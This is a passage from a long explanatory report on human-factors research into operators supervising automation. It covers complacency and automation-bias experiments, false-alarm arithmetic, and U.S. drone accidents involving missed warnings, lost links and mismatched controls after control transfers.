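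When participants had only the gauges to monitor, they caught failures very efficiently under both kinds of reliability. So they could see the faults, and missed them at other times because they were looking at the joystick and fuel tasks. The researchers had told them to focus on those tasks while also supervising the software.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missing a failure does not prove complacency. Someone with limited attention should check reliable automation less often than things that need constant work, so they will sometimes be looking elsewhere when it fails. To show complacency, a researcher must show that the person checked less often than was sensible.

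This is a good objection to many uses of the word "complacency", but Parasuraman's experiment partly answers it. Both groups had the same average number of failures to catch per block, but the variable-reliability group caught far more of them and was no worse at steering. The other group could apparently have checked the gauges more often with little harm to its steering.

Software that misses one fault in eight would be unacceptable on an aircraft, but the 1992 report suggests that complacency could still limit performance when automation is more than 99% reliable. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency in experts as well as beginners and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They treat acting on wrong automated advice as a related problem and see attention as central to both.

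### The missed oil-pressure warning

A Reaper crew missed a gauge in similar circumstances at Kandahar, Afghanistan, in November 2015. According to the U.S. Air Force accident report, the pilot and sensor operator were taxiing an aircraft with an oversensitive throttle and brakes that did not hold it properly. When the control tower reported gusts that didn't match the forecast, they had to recalculate some of their figures while still taxiing and finishing the last checklist items.

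A bearing in the engine's compressor was failing. The oil pressure began to climb three minutes and 20 seconds before takeoff, and had been in the red for 30 seconds when the pilot released the brakes. The reading changed colour in two places on the crew's displays, but no tone sounded. The sensor operator did not notice it until the aircraft was leaving the ground, and called for an abort when there was too little runway left to land on. The engine failed at about 500 feet, and the crash destroyed the aircraft and its weapons, worth $14.4 million in total.

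The officer who led the investigation reproduced the fault in a simulator and found both indications "easy to miss". Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that crews who re-created the accident also failed to notice the warning signs, but the accident report describes only the investigator's own simulation and does not mention anyone missing the warning in it. One person's impression is much weaker evidence than a detection rate from several crews. Still, the investigator found the indications easy to miss despite knowing which fault to expect, which suggests a display problem more than a careless crew.

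The investigator asked both crew members about fatigue and found no evidence that it contributed, although they were at the end of their duty day and the pilot had remarked, "We're both out of it." Even if fatigue did contribute, a tone would have helped a tired and busy crew most, because they could have heard it without looking at the right part of the screen.

### Boredom on long missions

Unlike the Kandahar crew, who had too much to do, crews in the middle of a mission often have too little. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied this with a deliberately dull simulation, described in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010). Each participant spent four hours supervising four uncrewed vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. The vehicles took almost an hour to cross the map. The software released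 only four targets, one each hour, so that nobody could find them all early. It prompted participants for a decision about its plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes.

Hart got complete data from 30 people, who worked in groups of three in a mock control room with snacks, phones and internet access. The mission required them to act only 1.87% of the time, about four and a half minutes in four hours. They worked 11.4% of the time, whichever schedule they were on, because they made extra work for themselves.

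People who interacted more with the system tended to find and destroy targets faster, but their vehicles did worse at tracking, which the software handled best when left alone. A bored operator may therefore interfere with automation that is working well, in addition to neglecting problems.

From video recordings, Hart estimated that participants gave the mission their full attention 34% of the time, watched it while doing something else 22% of the time, and paid no attention to it the other 44%. These shares probably depend a lot on the setting. Participants might have been less distracted in a control room without phones, and the $250 prize for the best performer probably reduced distraction too.

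It is less clear whether distraction did much harm. People who concentrated more did somewhat better, but the relationship was weak and narrowly missed statistical significance. Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) report in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* that participants concentrated less as the hours passed but generally responded faster to the system's prompts. Four of the five best performers were distracted more than a third of the time. The second-best performer, who scored 1% below the best, regularly switched between the mission and other things.

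Cummings and colleagues conclude that people can manage boredom by switching attention efficiently. This is plausible for a slow mission in which the software prompts the operator with a message or a flashing button, but it is much less reassuring when failures are silent. The crew at Kandahar had a little over three minutes to catch the oil pressure fault, and no prompt. An operator who looked away for five minutes at a time could do very well in this simulation and still miss that fault.

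### Does more automation make failures worse?

Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues tested whether more automation makes people worse at catching its failures in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. With more automation, people performed better and had less work while everything functioned normally, but they had poorer situation awareness and performed worse when the automation failed. Wickens and colleagues call this the "lumberjack effect", because a taller tree falls harder.

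The drawbacks were most likely to appear when automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. Suppose one drone warns its pilot about a storm on the route, and another plans a way around it. The first pilot still has to understand the weather to choose a new route, but the second can accept the drone's plan without thinking about the storm, and will be less prepared if the plan is bad.

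Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning looked for the same trade-off in more realistic work. In their study, published in 2020, professional operators ran a detailed simulation of a nuclear power plant with different degrees of automation, and the trade-off did not appear. They argued that designers of complex systems should not rely on a pattern drawn largely from simple laboratory tasks. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study had not properly tested the lumberjack effect.

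Both results could be right. Professional operators know how the plant works, which may help them understand a failure even if they haven't been following every step. They also have colleagues, alarms and written procedures that might catch what one person misses. A student alone at a screen has none of these. The studies may also have tested different kinds of failure. If a pump breaks, good automation may help the operators deal with it, but if the automation itself makes a wrong decision, they have to notice the error and manage without its help. Only the second situation tests whether they have come to depend on the automation. Realistic studies are also expensive, so they tend to have few participants and can miss a moderate effect.

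A better test would give professionals and novices the same automation at several levels, then make it fail in the same ways, with and without an alarm. It would need enough crews to detect any drop in performance that matters in practice. If only the novices performed worse at higher levels of automation, expertise would explain the disagreement. If professionals also performed worse, but only when no alarm sounded, the display would explain it.

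Drone operations share features with both kinds of study. A Reaper crew, like the nuclear operators, consists of trained professionals with checklists. But a single pilot watching several highly automated aircraft is closer to the student in the laboratory in having no second crew member to notice a gauge.

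## When do operators trust automation too much or too little?

Operators tend to trust automation too much when it is usually right and checking it takes effort, and too little when it has raised many false alarms. One person can make both mistakes with the same system, for example by ignoring its alarms but assuming that nothing is wrong when it is silent. These mistakes differ from inattention, such as missing a gauge while looking elsewhere, because the automation's silence, advice or readings mislead the operator.

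### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named three ways people use automation badly. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, *disuse* is neglecting or underusing it, and *abuse* is automating a task without proper regard for the effect on the people who work with it. Operators are responsible for misuse and disuse, and designers and managers are responsible for abuse. For example, a company commits abuse if it installs a cheap sensor that sets off 50 false alarms per shift, and its pilots will probably respond with disuse.

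In 2004, John Lee and Katrina See defined trust as the attitude that something will help you achieve your goals when you are uncertain and vulnerable. Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the automation can do. The same software may be excellent at navigation but poor at recognising vehicles, or work well by day and badly at dusk. A pilot who trusts it moderately at everything will therefore trust it too much at some tasks and too little at others.

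Trusting advice is also different from following it. A pilot with ten seconds to decide may have no time to check the advice and may follow it despite distrusting it. Researchers therefore can't conclude that someone trusted bad advice just because they followed it.

### Automation bias

Automation bias means following an automated cue instead of checking the evidence oneself. It can lead to an *error of omission*, in which the operator does nothing because no alert has sounded, or an *error of commission*, in which the operator follows a wrong alert or instruction.

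*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who flew a simulated aircraft with and without a computerised aid. Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students kept a target centred with a joystick while watching a map and four gauges. Over eight flights of about eight minutes each, they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. For half the students, an aid announced the events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. The researchers had warned these students that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right.

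Students with the aid missed 41% of the six unannounced events on average, compared with 3% for students without it. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, even though the correct information was on their screens.

The aid was still useful overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it, because it helped them on the 88 events it handled properly. Removing it would have prevented some errors but caused a larger number of others, so removal would make sense only if the events the aid got wrong were much more dangerous than the rest.

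Excessive trust doesn't fully explain the errors, because students relied too much on the aid even though they underestimated it. They guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Errors were more common among students who felt that the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the task.

Wrong advice may also do more damage than missing advice. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, let people get used to a working decision aid, then made it give either a wrong recommendation or none. The wrong recommendation reduced accuracy much more. This makes sense, because people who get no recommendation know they have to find the answer themselves.

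In a follow-up experiment with 144 students, Skitka found that pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as people working alone. A reminder on the display to verify each instruction didn't help either. Training that explained automation bias reduced errors of commission but not of omission. In the pairs, however, the second student was also solving multiplication problems, and neither student had a clearly separate job. A Reaper's sensor operator has specific things to check during landing, so the result for pairs may not apply to Reaper crews.

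### Professional pilots

In 1998, Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator of a highly automated cockpit. In some events, the automation failed to carry out a change that the pilot had programmed, such as a new altitude or heading, and the displays showed the discrepancy. The pilots missed about 55% of these failures. In another event, a false message warned of an engine fire, but the other engine indications were normal. Every pilot who received it shut down the engine.

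When the pilots later described their decisions, they often remembered other signs of fire that had not been there. Such false memories can also mislead accident investigators, because a crew may honestly report that several indications agreed when there was only one.

How pilots monitor their instruments may contribute to such errors. Olson (2001) reports in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* that pilots of automated airliners have moved from scanning all their instruments to checking particular readings to confirm that the aircraft is doing what they expect. This works well when their expectations are right, but they can easily miss a change they did not anticipate. In one simulator study, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the computer page with the information they needed to detect an error still missed it, because the page was cluttered with similar numbers.

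### Does accountability or experience reduce the bias?

Mosier and colleagues also tried making pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable were more likely to check the automation against other cues and less likely to make errors. This pattern, which the researchers found after the experiment, does not show that feeling accountable caused the checking, because conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

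Accountability did help students in an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds, but accountability for other things, such as tracking, did not have this effect. The results of the two experiments may differ because airline pilots already feel responsible for the aircraft, so another instruction changes little, whereas students in a laboratory start with much less at stake. A company that wants its pilots to check carefully should probably hold them accountable for that specifically, and not for speed.

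Experience does not reliably protect operators from trusting automation too much. Mosier's group found that more experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission, perhaps because they had learned that the automation rarely fails.

The pilots in these experiments used fairly simple alarms and cockpit messages. Modern AI can advise on many more questions and explain a wrong answer persuasively, so the size of the bias could be quite different. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment on AI advice in 2024, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Wrong AI suggestions have also made radiologists at all levels of experience less accurate at reading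 mammograms. Both findings suggest that automation bias extends to AI advice, but trained drone crews may behave differently from radiologists and the public. A direct test would give current crews an AI adviser on a realistic mission, make it wrong on a few important decisions, and compare them with crews who had no adviser.

### Missed failures and false alarms

An alarm, like a human observer, can catch more faults only by raising more false alarms, so its designer has to balance the two. Joachim Meyer, an engineer who studies warnings, distinguishes two responses that this choice affects. *Compliance* is acting when the alarm sounds, and *reliance* is assuming all is well when it is silent. In the simplest version of the theory, false alarms reduce compliance and missed faults reduce reliance.

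Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens tested this in a series of drone simulations. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) had 39 student pilots fly a drone to a series of targets, report on what they saw, search for camouflaged objects along the way and watch gauges for system failures. Each pilot faced ten 30-second failures. One group had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm missed three failures and gave one false alarm, and the fourth group's missed one failure and gave three false alarms. The researchers called both imperfect alarms 60% reliable and told the pilots which kind of mistake to expect.

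All four groups caught every failure when they had little else to do. The table shows what happened when a failure occurred while they were inspecting a target, and how much they watched the gauges in quieter periods.

| Alarm | Failures caught when busy | Average response time when busy | Delay before looking at gauges when busy | Share of looking time spent on gauges in quiet periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
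| None | 92% | 11.5 s | 19 s | 13% |
| Perfect | 100% | 4.8 s | 4.5 s | 6% |
| Mostly misses failures | 58% | 14.8 s | 4 s | 19% |
| Mostly gives false alarms | 42% | 23.3 s | 16 s | 11% |

Busy pilots did worse with either an alarm that missed failures or one that gave false alarms than with no alarm at all. Pilots who expected misses looked at the gauges within about four seconds when the alarm sounded. They also watched the gauges more than anyone else in quiet periods, but still missed many failures when busy. Pilots who expected false alarms took about 16 seconds to look, then spent several more seconds checking whether the fault was real. The direction of these results is plausible, but the exact percentages are not very reliable, because each group had only about ten pilots and each pilot faced only a handful of failures while busy.

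Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, used more alarms and more failures. Thirty-two students steered with a joystick while judging whether a hard-to-read gauge was out of range. Over 80 trials, half of which had a failure, one imperfect alarm missed 32 failures and the other gave 32 false alarms. The students' sensitivity (d′), which measures how well they told failures from normal readings, was 3.03 with no alarm, 2.61 with the alarm that missed failures and 2.04 with the one that gave false alarms.

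False alarms also made students steer worse while the alarm was silent, apparently because they kept checking the gauge. The checks were unnecessary because that alarm never missed a failure. The students had lost trust in the alarm's silence as well as its sound, so these two kinds of trust are less separate than the simplest theory implies.

This does not mean designers should always prefer misses to false alarms. The alarm in the 2006 experiment sounded on 72 of 80 trials, far more often than most operators would tolerate. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of warnings about nearby aircraft, found that systems that missed conflicts hurt performance, and that a ratio of four false alarms to each miss improved it. Pilots may accept an unnecessary warning more readily if they can see the other aircraft on a display and understand what triggered the warning.

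### Is an aid below 70% reliability worse than none?

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon reviewed earlier experiments and proposed that people do worse with an aid than without one if it is right less than about 70% of the time. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues tested this for the FAA in *Separation Management* (2012), using a more formal analysis of 12 studies. More reliable aids produced better results, and the estimated break-even point was 65%. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, so the threshold is too uncertain to use as a design rule.

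Bartlett and McCarley found in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* that aids with 85% or 96% reliability improved people's performance, but one with 60% reliability did not. This is consistent with a threshold between 60% and 85%, although an aid that fails to help does not necessarily do harm. People also relied too little on the two more reliable aids and would have performed better by giving them more weight.

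In principle, extra information should never make operators worse off, because they can ignore it. Even an aid that is right only 60% of the time provides a little information on a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely. If operators do worse with it, the reason must be how they use it, such as following it too often or losing time to its interruptions. The reliability below which an aid does harm should therefore depend on the task. In the 2005 drone simulation, alarms that were 60% reliable didn't harm failure detection when pilots had time to check the gauges, but harmed it a lot when pilots were busy.

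"Reliability" is also an ambiguous measure. Rein and colleagues evaluated software that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft are likely to come too close. Its reliability was above 65% if they counted every pair of aircraft for which it correctly gave no warning, but below 39% if they counted none of those pairs. An alarm is silent most of the time, so counting every correct silence can make it look very reliable even if most of its warnings are wrong.

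### Why most alarms from an accurate system can be false

Suppose a serious engine fault occurs once in every 1,000 flight hours. An alarm detects 99% of the faults, and sounds in only 1% of the hours without one. These are the expected results over 100,000 hours:

| | Fault | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| Alarm is silent | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |

The alarm is right in 99% of all hours, but only 99 of its 1,098 warnings are genuine, or about 9%. The reason is that hours without a fault are so much more common that 1% of them outnumber nearly all the real faults. In general, if *p* is the probability of a fault, *h* the share of faults that set off the alarm and *f* the share of normal hours that do so, the probability that a warning is genuine is

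*hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise this probability to about one half.

A pilot who flies 500 hours a year with the original alarm will hear it five or six times a year, but will have a real fault only about once every two years. About 60% of pilots will get through their first year without a genuine warning. They have good evidence that any given alarm is probably false, but if they always ignore it, they will ignore warnings of nearly every fault it was installed to catch.

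There are about 11 warnings for each real fault, so checking a warning is worthwhile if missing a fault would do more than 11 times as much harm as making the check. A 30-second look at other gauges is easily worthwhile when a missed fault could destroy an aircraft worth millions of dollars.

A pilot of a single-engine drone who shut down the engine at every warning would shut down ten healthy engines for each faulty one. The best policy is to treat the alarm as a reason to check, which only works if the pilot has time and some other evidence to check against.

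### The July 2022 Reaper crash in Romania

A Reaper crew acted on a false engine reading on 14 July 2022. Air Combat Command's *ACC releases Abbreviated Accident Investigation Board Report for MQ-9A crash* (2023) gives the crash location only as Europe, but *Pilot error blamed for July 2022 crash of Air Force Reaper* (Moore-Carrillo, 2023) cites local media that placed the crash near the air base at Campia Turzii, Romania.

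Soon after a mission crew took over from the launch crew, the aircraft's control systems began to malfunction. The mission crew ran the checklists, turned back and returned control to the launch crew for landing. The launch crew wrongly diagnosed "stuck torque", a fault in which the engine's power output does not change as it should. The pilot decided the only way to land was to shut down the engine and glide.

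Over the airfield, the pilot cut off the fuel and feathered the propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the air to reduce drag. The engine stopped, but because of the earlier malfunctions the display suggested it was still running. The crew believed they had power and tried to abandon the landing and go around for another attempt. The aircraft could not climb and crashed southeast of the airfield. Nobody was hurt, but the $14.6 million Reaper was destroyed.

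Air Combat Command attributed the crash to pilot error, citing poor basic airmanship and "channelized attention", which means concentrating on one thing and neglecting others. There is a good case for this, because the pilot had cut off the fuel and an engine cannot run for long without it. The crew also knew the aircraft was malfunctioning, so they had reason to doubt the display.

The reading would have seemed less strange to a crew who believed the torque was stuck. They already thought the engine was not responding properly to commands, so they could easily have inferred that the shutdown had failed too. On this account, they trusted the false reading because it fit their wrong diagnosis, not because they had unusual faith in displays.

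It is also unclear how much better evidence they had. The U.S. Air Force report on the December 2024 accident in the Mediterranean describes other signs of lost thrust, including falling airspeed, descent and no response to the throttle. These signs are less informative during a glide to land, when the aircraft is supposed to be descending. The clearest test is to add power and see whether the aircraft climbs, but if it doesn't, a crew testing near the ground may be too low to recover.

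Looking at the propeller could have helped the Reaper crew in Romania. In June 2015, a Predator pilot who received indications of an engine failure told the sensor operator to turn the camera towards the engine, and they saw that the propeller had stopped, according to the U.S. Air Force. That crew was flying a different aircraft and was not landing. The check would have been useful in Romania only if the Reaper's camera could see the propeller and the crew had time to look.

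Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Propeller Failure Cited as Cause in Predator Crash* describes another accident, near Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, in which a propeller failed and the crews misinterpreted their instruments. A reading that stays the same can be a warning. When a pilot cuts off the fuel, for example, the engine readings should fall. If they don't, either the command or the display has failed, and the pilot needs to find out which before relying on the engine.

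The crew relied on a false reading, but saying that they "trusted the automation too much" adds little unless they disregarded other evidence. One test would be to put other Reaper crews in a simulator with the same malfunctions and the same false reading, without telling them about the accident. If most of them also tried to go around, the display and the available checks would deserve more of the blame than this crew.

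## What goes wrong when a link fails or control changes hands?

When control passes from software to a pilot, or from one console to another, the aircraft starts responding to the controls on the receiving side. If those controls are in the wrong position, the aircraft can lose engine power within seconds. If the link is lost, the aircraft follows a stored plan that nobody can correct and that may be out of date. Distance makes both problems worse because it deprives the pilot of sound, motion and a wide view, and delays what the pilot does see.

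### What distance removes

Moore-Carrillo reports that the Reaper crew in Romania tried to go around without knowing their engine had stopped. A pilot on board would normally have heard it stop and felt the aircraft slow down.

A remote pilot also relies on cameras and cannot look out of a window to find the horizon. In September 2022, a camera failed on a Reaper from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada while the aircraft was near the ground. Air Combat Command reported that the failure disoriented and distracted all four crew members. While trying to go around, the pilot pulled the throttle back to idle instead of pushing it to full power. The pilot did not look at the sensor operator's display, which could have shown whether the aircraft was level. The instructor concentrated on fixing the pilot's video and did not make sure that the pilot was carrying out the go-around properly.

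### Link delay

A radio signal takes about a third of a millisecond to travel 100 kilometres, so nearly all the delay on a line-of-sight link comes from encoding, processing and displaying the data. Over a satellite link, a command takes roughly 1.2 seconds to reach a Reaper, far longer than the limits for ordinary piloted aircraft allow. A US military specification from 1980 allowed at most 0.1 seconds between a pilot's input and the aircraft's response for good handling, and 0.25 seconds for handling that was only just acceptable in an emergency.

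Delay matters because a late correction can push the wrong way. Suppose gusts make the nose swing up and down in a regular cycle. The controls change how fast the nose moves, so its position already lags a quarter of a cycle behind the pilot's input. If delay adds another quarter, the correction takes effect half a cycle late, when the nose has swung to the other side, and makes the swing bigger. The pilot can therefore correct only swings that last longer than about four times the total delay:

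shortest controllable cycle ≈ 4 × (pilot's delay + link delay)

This rule follows from a simple version of the "crossover model", which the engineer Duane McRuer developed in the 1960s. A pilot on board who steers continuously has a delay of about a quarter of a second, and so can handle cycles that last about one second or more. If the link adds a round-trip delay of 1.25 seconds between aircraft and pilot, the shortest cycle the pilot can handle rises to six seconds. A Reaper at 100 knots covers about 300 metres in that time. A round trip over a satellite may well take longer, which would raise the limit further.

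People can control a remote machine despite long delays if it stays still between commands. In 1963, Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell had volunteers operate a remote manipulator arm with delays of about one to three seconds. The volunteers made a small movement, waited to see the result and then made the next one. A remote pilot landing an aircraft cannot do this, because the aircraft keeps moving during the wait.

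### Planning for a lost link

The National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) describes an operator that was badly prepared for a lost link. The Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, addressed it to US Customs and Border Protection after one of the agency's Predator Bs crashed near Nogales, Arizona. Predator B is the manufacturer's name for the Reaper.

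A contractor had designed several looping routes for the aircraft to fly until the link returned. If the link never returned, the aircraft could not land and would circle until it ran out of fuel and crashed somewhere on the loop. The agency had no standard, safety-based method for choosing the routes, which took too little account of the people and property below. The Board wanted routes that avoided people and ended at a safe place to crash.

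Pilots did not fully understand the routes either. One pilot entered a lost-link altitude at the start of the mission, as required, but did not raise it when the aircraft moved to an area that needed a higher setting. If the link had failed there, the aircraft could have descended out of its reserved airspace. It would also have been harder to contact, because a low aircraft drops out of the ground antenna's line of sight sooner.

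The agency also changed some routes without telling air traffic controllers. Controllers expected the aircraft to fly the same course at 15,000 feet as it had during earlier lost links, but it was gliding towards the ground. SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*, an entry in an online aviation safety encyclopedia, reproduces parts of the Board's factual report on the accident.

Outdated routes remained a hazard ten years later. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* into a Reaper crash in May 2017 describes a landing crew who took over the aircraft and tried to send it a new emergency mission. The pilot's display briefly showed a message that the station was transmitting the plan, but the attempt failed. The message did not confirm that the aircraft had received the plan.

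Interference from another Reaper on the ground blocked a Reaper's downlink during its final approach. About a minute later the landing crew cut the uplink, as the emergency procedure required, and the aircraft began following the last plan it had received from the mission crew. That plan took it away from the airfield through more waypoints than it had fuel to reach. The mission crew could not take back control because the landing crew had already switched off the aircraft's satellite modem, a common practice that freed the mission crew for other work. The aircraft crashed two hours and 13 minutes after the downlink failed.

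A link that works in only one direction is also dangerous. In February 2016 a Predator crew stopped receiving usable data from their aircraft but kept steering it. The U.S. Air Force found that the crew had not followed the checklist for this failure, and that their "ill-informed control inputs" put the aircraft into a spin. An underperforming turbocharger had distracted them.

### Nogales, April 2006

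The Nogales control station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot, who worked for the manufacturer, General Atomics, flew from the first, and a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the second. Each console had a "condition lever", whose function depended on what the console was controlling:

| Lever position | On the pilot's console | On the camera console |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris wider |
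| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Feathers the propeller | Narrows the iris |

The camera operator normally left the lever in the middle.

The pilot began a second shift at 3:00 a.m. Soon afterwards a screen on the first console went blank, then came back with frozen data. The pilot decided to switch to the second console, and the agent left the control station. The checklist required the pilot to match the second console's levers to the first's before switching, and an avionics technician was supposed to help. The pilot was in a "hurry", according to a passage SKYbrary quotes, and did not use the checklist. A lever on the second console was still in the position that had locked the iris. When control switched, that position closed the fuel valve and the engine stopped.

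A warning sounded, but the station used the same tone for every fault, and the technician thought it meant a lost satellite connection. The second console's main display did not normally show engine readings, because a camera operator does not need them. The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why, and switched off the ground transmitter so that the aircraft would begin its lost-link route.

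The route began with a climb, which the aircraft could not make without engine power. It glided out of contact and hit the ground at about 3:50, within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if the station had helped them diagnose the failure quickly.

When the engine failed, the aircraft switched to battery power and turned off its satellite equipment and the transponder that gave controllers its position and altitude. Carrigan, Long and colleagues point out in *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash* that the automatic restart system needed the satellite signal, so the engine failure disabled that system too.

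The Board named the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor from the control station as the probable causes. The pilot had 519 hours on the earlier Predator, which had no condition lever, but only 27 on the Predator B. The pilot was allowed to fly the Predator B only with an instructor present. According to Carrigan and colleagues, the instructor noticed the wrong lever positions almost immediately after arriving, but by then it was too late.

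The Board also blamed unresolved console failures, poor maintenance by General Atomics and weak supervision by the agency. The consoles had locked up nine times in three months, twice on the day of the accident, and staff had treated this as routine. In July 2004, the engine of a similar aircraft flown by the Coast Guard had stopped when its crew switched positions, but the crew restarted it.

### Kanoya, August 2023

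At Kanoya the Reaper's software responded to a lost link as designed, by starting a go-around, and the aircraft crashed because the link came back. The U.S. Air Force report gives the times to the second:

| Time after touchdown | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The aircraft touches down; the pilot sets the throttle to idle |
| 3 s | The uplink fails; the software commands full power |
| 12 s | The aircraft lifts off again |
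| 18 s | The uplink returns; the engine obeys the pilot's idle throttle |
| 22 s | The aircraft stalls and begins to descend |
| 29 s | The pilot pushes the throttle fully forward and raises the nose steeply |
| 33 s | The aircraft hits the runway |

During the 15 seconds without an uplink, the crew could have prevented the crash by pushing the throttle forward to match the software's setting, or by switching off the ground transmitter, which would have left the software in control. Both were standard practice among launch and landing crews, and the cockpit recording shows that the pilot knew about the second. Once the uplink returned, the crew had four seconds before the stall.

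The pilot's earlier decision to land by hand also mattered. If software had already been landing the aircraft, the Reaper's lost-link logic would have kept the software in control when the link returned, and the idle throttle would have had no effect.

The board found two causes, the loss of the uplink and the crew's failure to carry out and check the go-around. It also criticised the pilot for pitching up too steeply, which deepened the stall. General Atomics found a damaged antenna cable that maintainers had replaced ten days earlier. The damage forced the crew to use a poorer antenna arrangement for landing. The ground terminal was misaligned and its fibre-optic connection was degraded. General Atomics could not work out why the uplink returned.

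The board also found that the crew "overlooked" the warnings, which were a loud beep, a red message and a change of camera. It used an HFACS code for a person who understands a warning but sets it aside to deal with something more urgent. That code fits poorly with the board's statement that the crew knew the aircraft was going around but did not know it had entered lost-link logic. They may have noticed each cue without working out what would happen when the link returned.

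Switching off the transmitter is not always the right response. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that investigators found cutting the link was the primary cause of another Reaper crash, which did $16.1 million of damage. When the crew kept the link in a simulator, the aircraft still hit the runway hard, but they could control it until it stopped. Pilots therefore have to know what the software will do before they decide whether to let it take over, and near the ground they may have only seconds to work this out.

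### Africa, February 2024

No link failed in the third accident, at an undisclosed airfield in Africa. The pilot started an automatic takeoff, and the software set the engine to 100% power. The next checklist step was to move the throttle to 100% to match, but the pilot left it at zero, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident General Atomics MQ-9A Reaper 13-4231, Sunday 11 February 2024*. This made no difference while the software was flying. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pilot Errors Led to $25 Million Loss of MQ-9 Drone in Africa* describes what followed:

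| Time after takeoff | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 s | The pilot switches off automatic takeoff; engine power falls towards idle |
| Just over 30 s | The sensor operator asks why the aircraft is climbing slowly |
| 39 s | Last moment at which more throttle would probably have saved the aircraft |
| 43 s | The pilot advances the throttle to 100% |
| 44 s | The aircraft hits the ground |

Warnings of falling engine performance appeared when the pilot switched off the automation. The sensor operator thought something mechanical had failed, and the pilot made an emergency radio call before moving the throttle. The board said the pilot should have prioritised analysing the problem and flying the aircraft over making the call.

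Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released* gives the board's two causes as the missed checklist step and the late use of the throttle. It lists poor crew coordination and the low altitude at which the pilot switched off the automation as contributing factors. The crew had been rushed and confused on the ground. When a support officer tried to go over the takeoff data, the pilot said they would "get it on the roll".

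No rule prohibited switching off the automation at such a low altitude. Crews from this squadron were used to doing it because airspace restrictions at their home base in New Mexico required turns soon after takeoff. The habit made sense there, but in Africa it left crews less time to recover from a mistake.

### Controls that did not match

In all three accidents, the receiving controls disagreed with the state that the aircraft was in before the transfer. This is an inference from reading the reports together, because the boards investigated the crashes separately and assigned different causes. Two other accidents fit the same pattern:

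| Accident | State before the transfer | Setting on the receiving controls |
|---|---|---|
| Nogales, 2006 | Fuel valve open | Fuel valve closed |
| Reaper, November 2015 | Forward thrust | Reverse thrust |
| Predator, March 2016 | Emergency mission under way | Idle throttle |
| Kanoya, 2023 | Full power | Idle throttle |
| Africa, 2024 | Full power | Idle throttle |

In November 2015, a generator failure forced a Reaper crew to hand their aircraft to the nearest landing crew, who had not calibrated their station for a Reaper. The propeller went into reverse thrust as soon as they took over, according to the U.S. Air Force. The aircraft stalled and lost about 8,000 feet in under a minute. The original crew regained control, but the flight control equipment had failed, so they steered the aircraft into unpopulated ground. A transfer of control can also go wrong within a single station. In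 Nevada in December 2012, a misconfigured throttle put a Reaper into reverse thrust once the pilot turned off the autopilot's altitude hold, the U.S. Air Force found.

The March 2016 accident closely resembled Nogales, except that the link also failed in one direction. A Predator pilot's console froze, and the crew moved control to the sensor operator's console. The lever that had zoomed the camera there became the throttle, and it was at idle. The downlink failed after a few seconds, but the uplink still worked, so their console still controlled the aircraft. The crew assumed that both links had failed and that the aircraft was flying home on its emergency mission. With the throttle at idle and the autopilot holding airspeed, the aircraft descended until it hit the ground about 15 minutes after the switch.

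The U.S. Air Force board blamed the lack of any clear sign that the uplink was still working. It also criticised the checklists, which did not tell the crew to match the throttle settings. An unscheduled visit by an instructor added to the confusion. The instructor and the pilot, who had 74 hours on the Predator, each believed the other had taken charge of the emergency.

A lever on a control station normally sends a command and shows the pilot, by its position, what that command is. When software takes over the engine, the lever stays where the pilot last left it and no longer shows the real setting. The mismatch is harmless until the aircraft starts responding to the lever again, so the crew gets no feedback about it while there is still plenty of time to correct the lever position.

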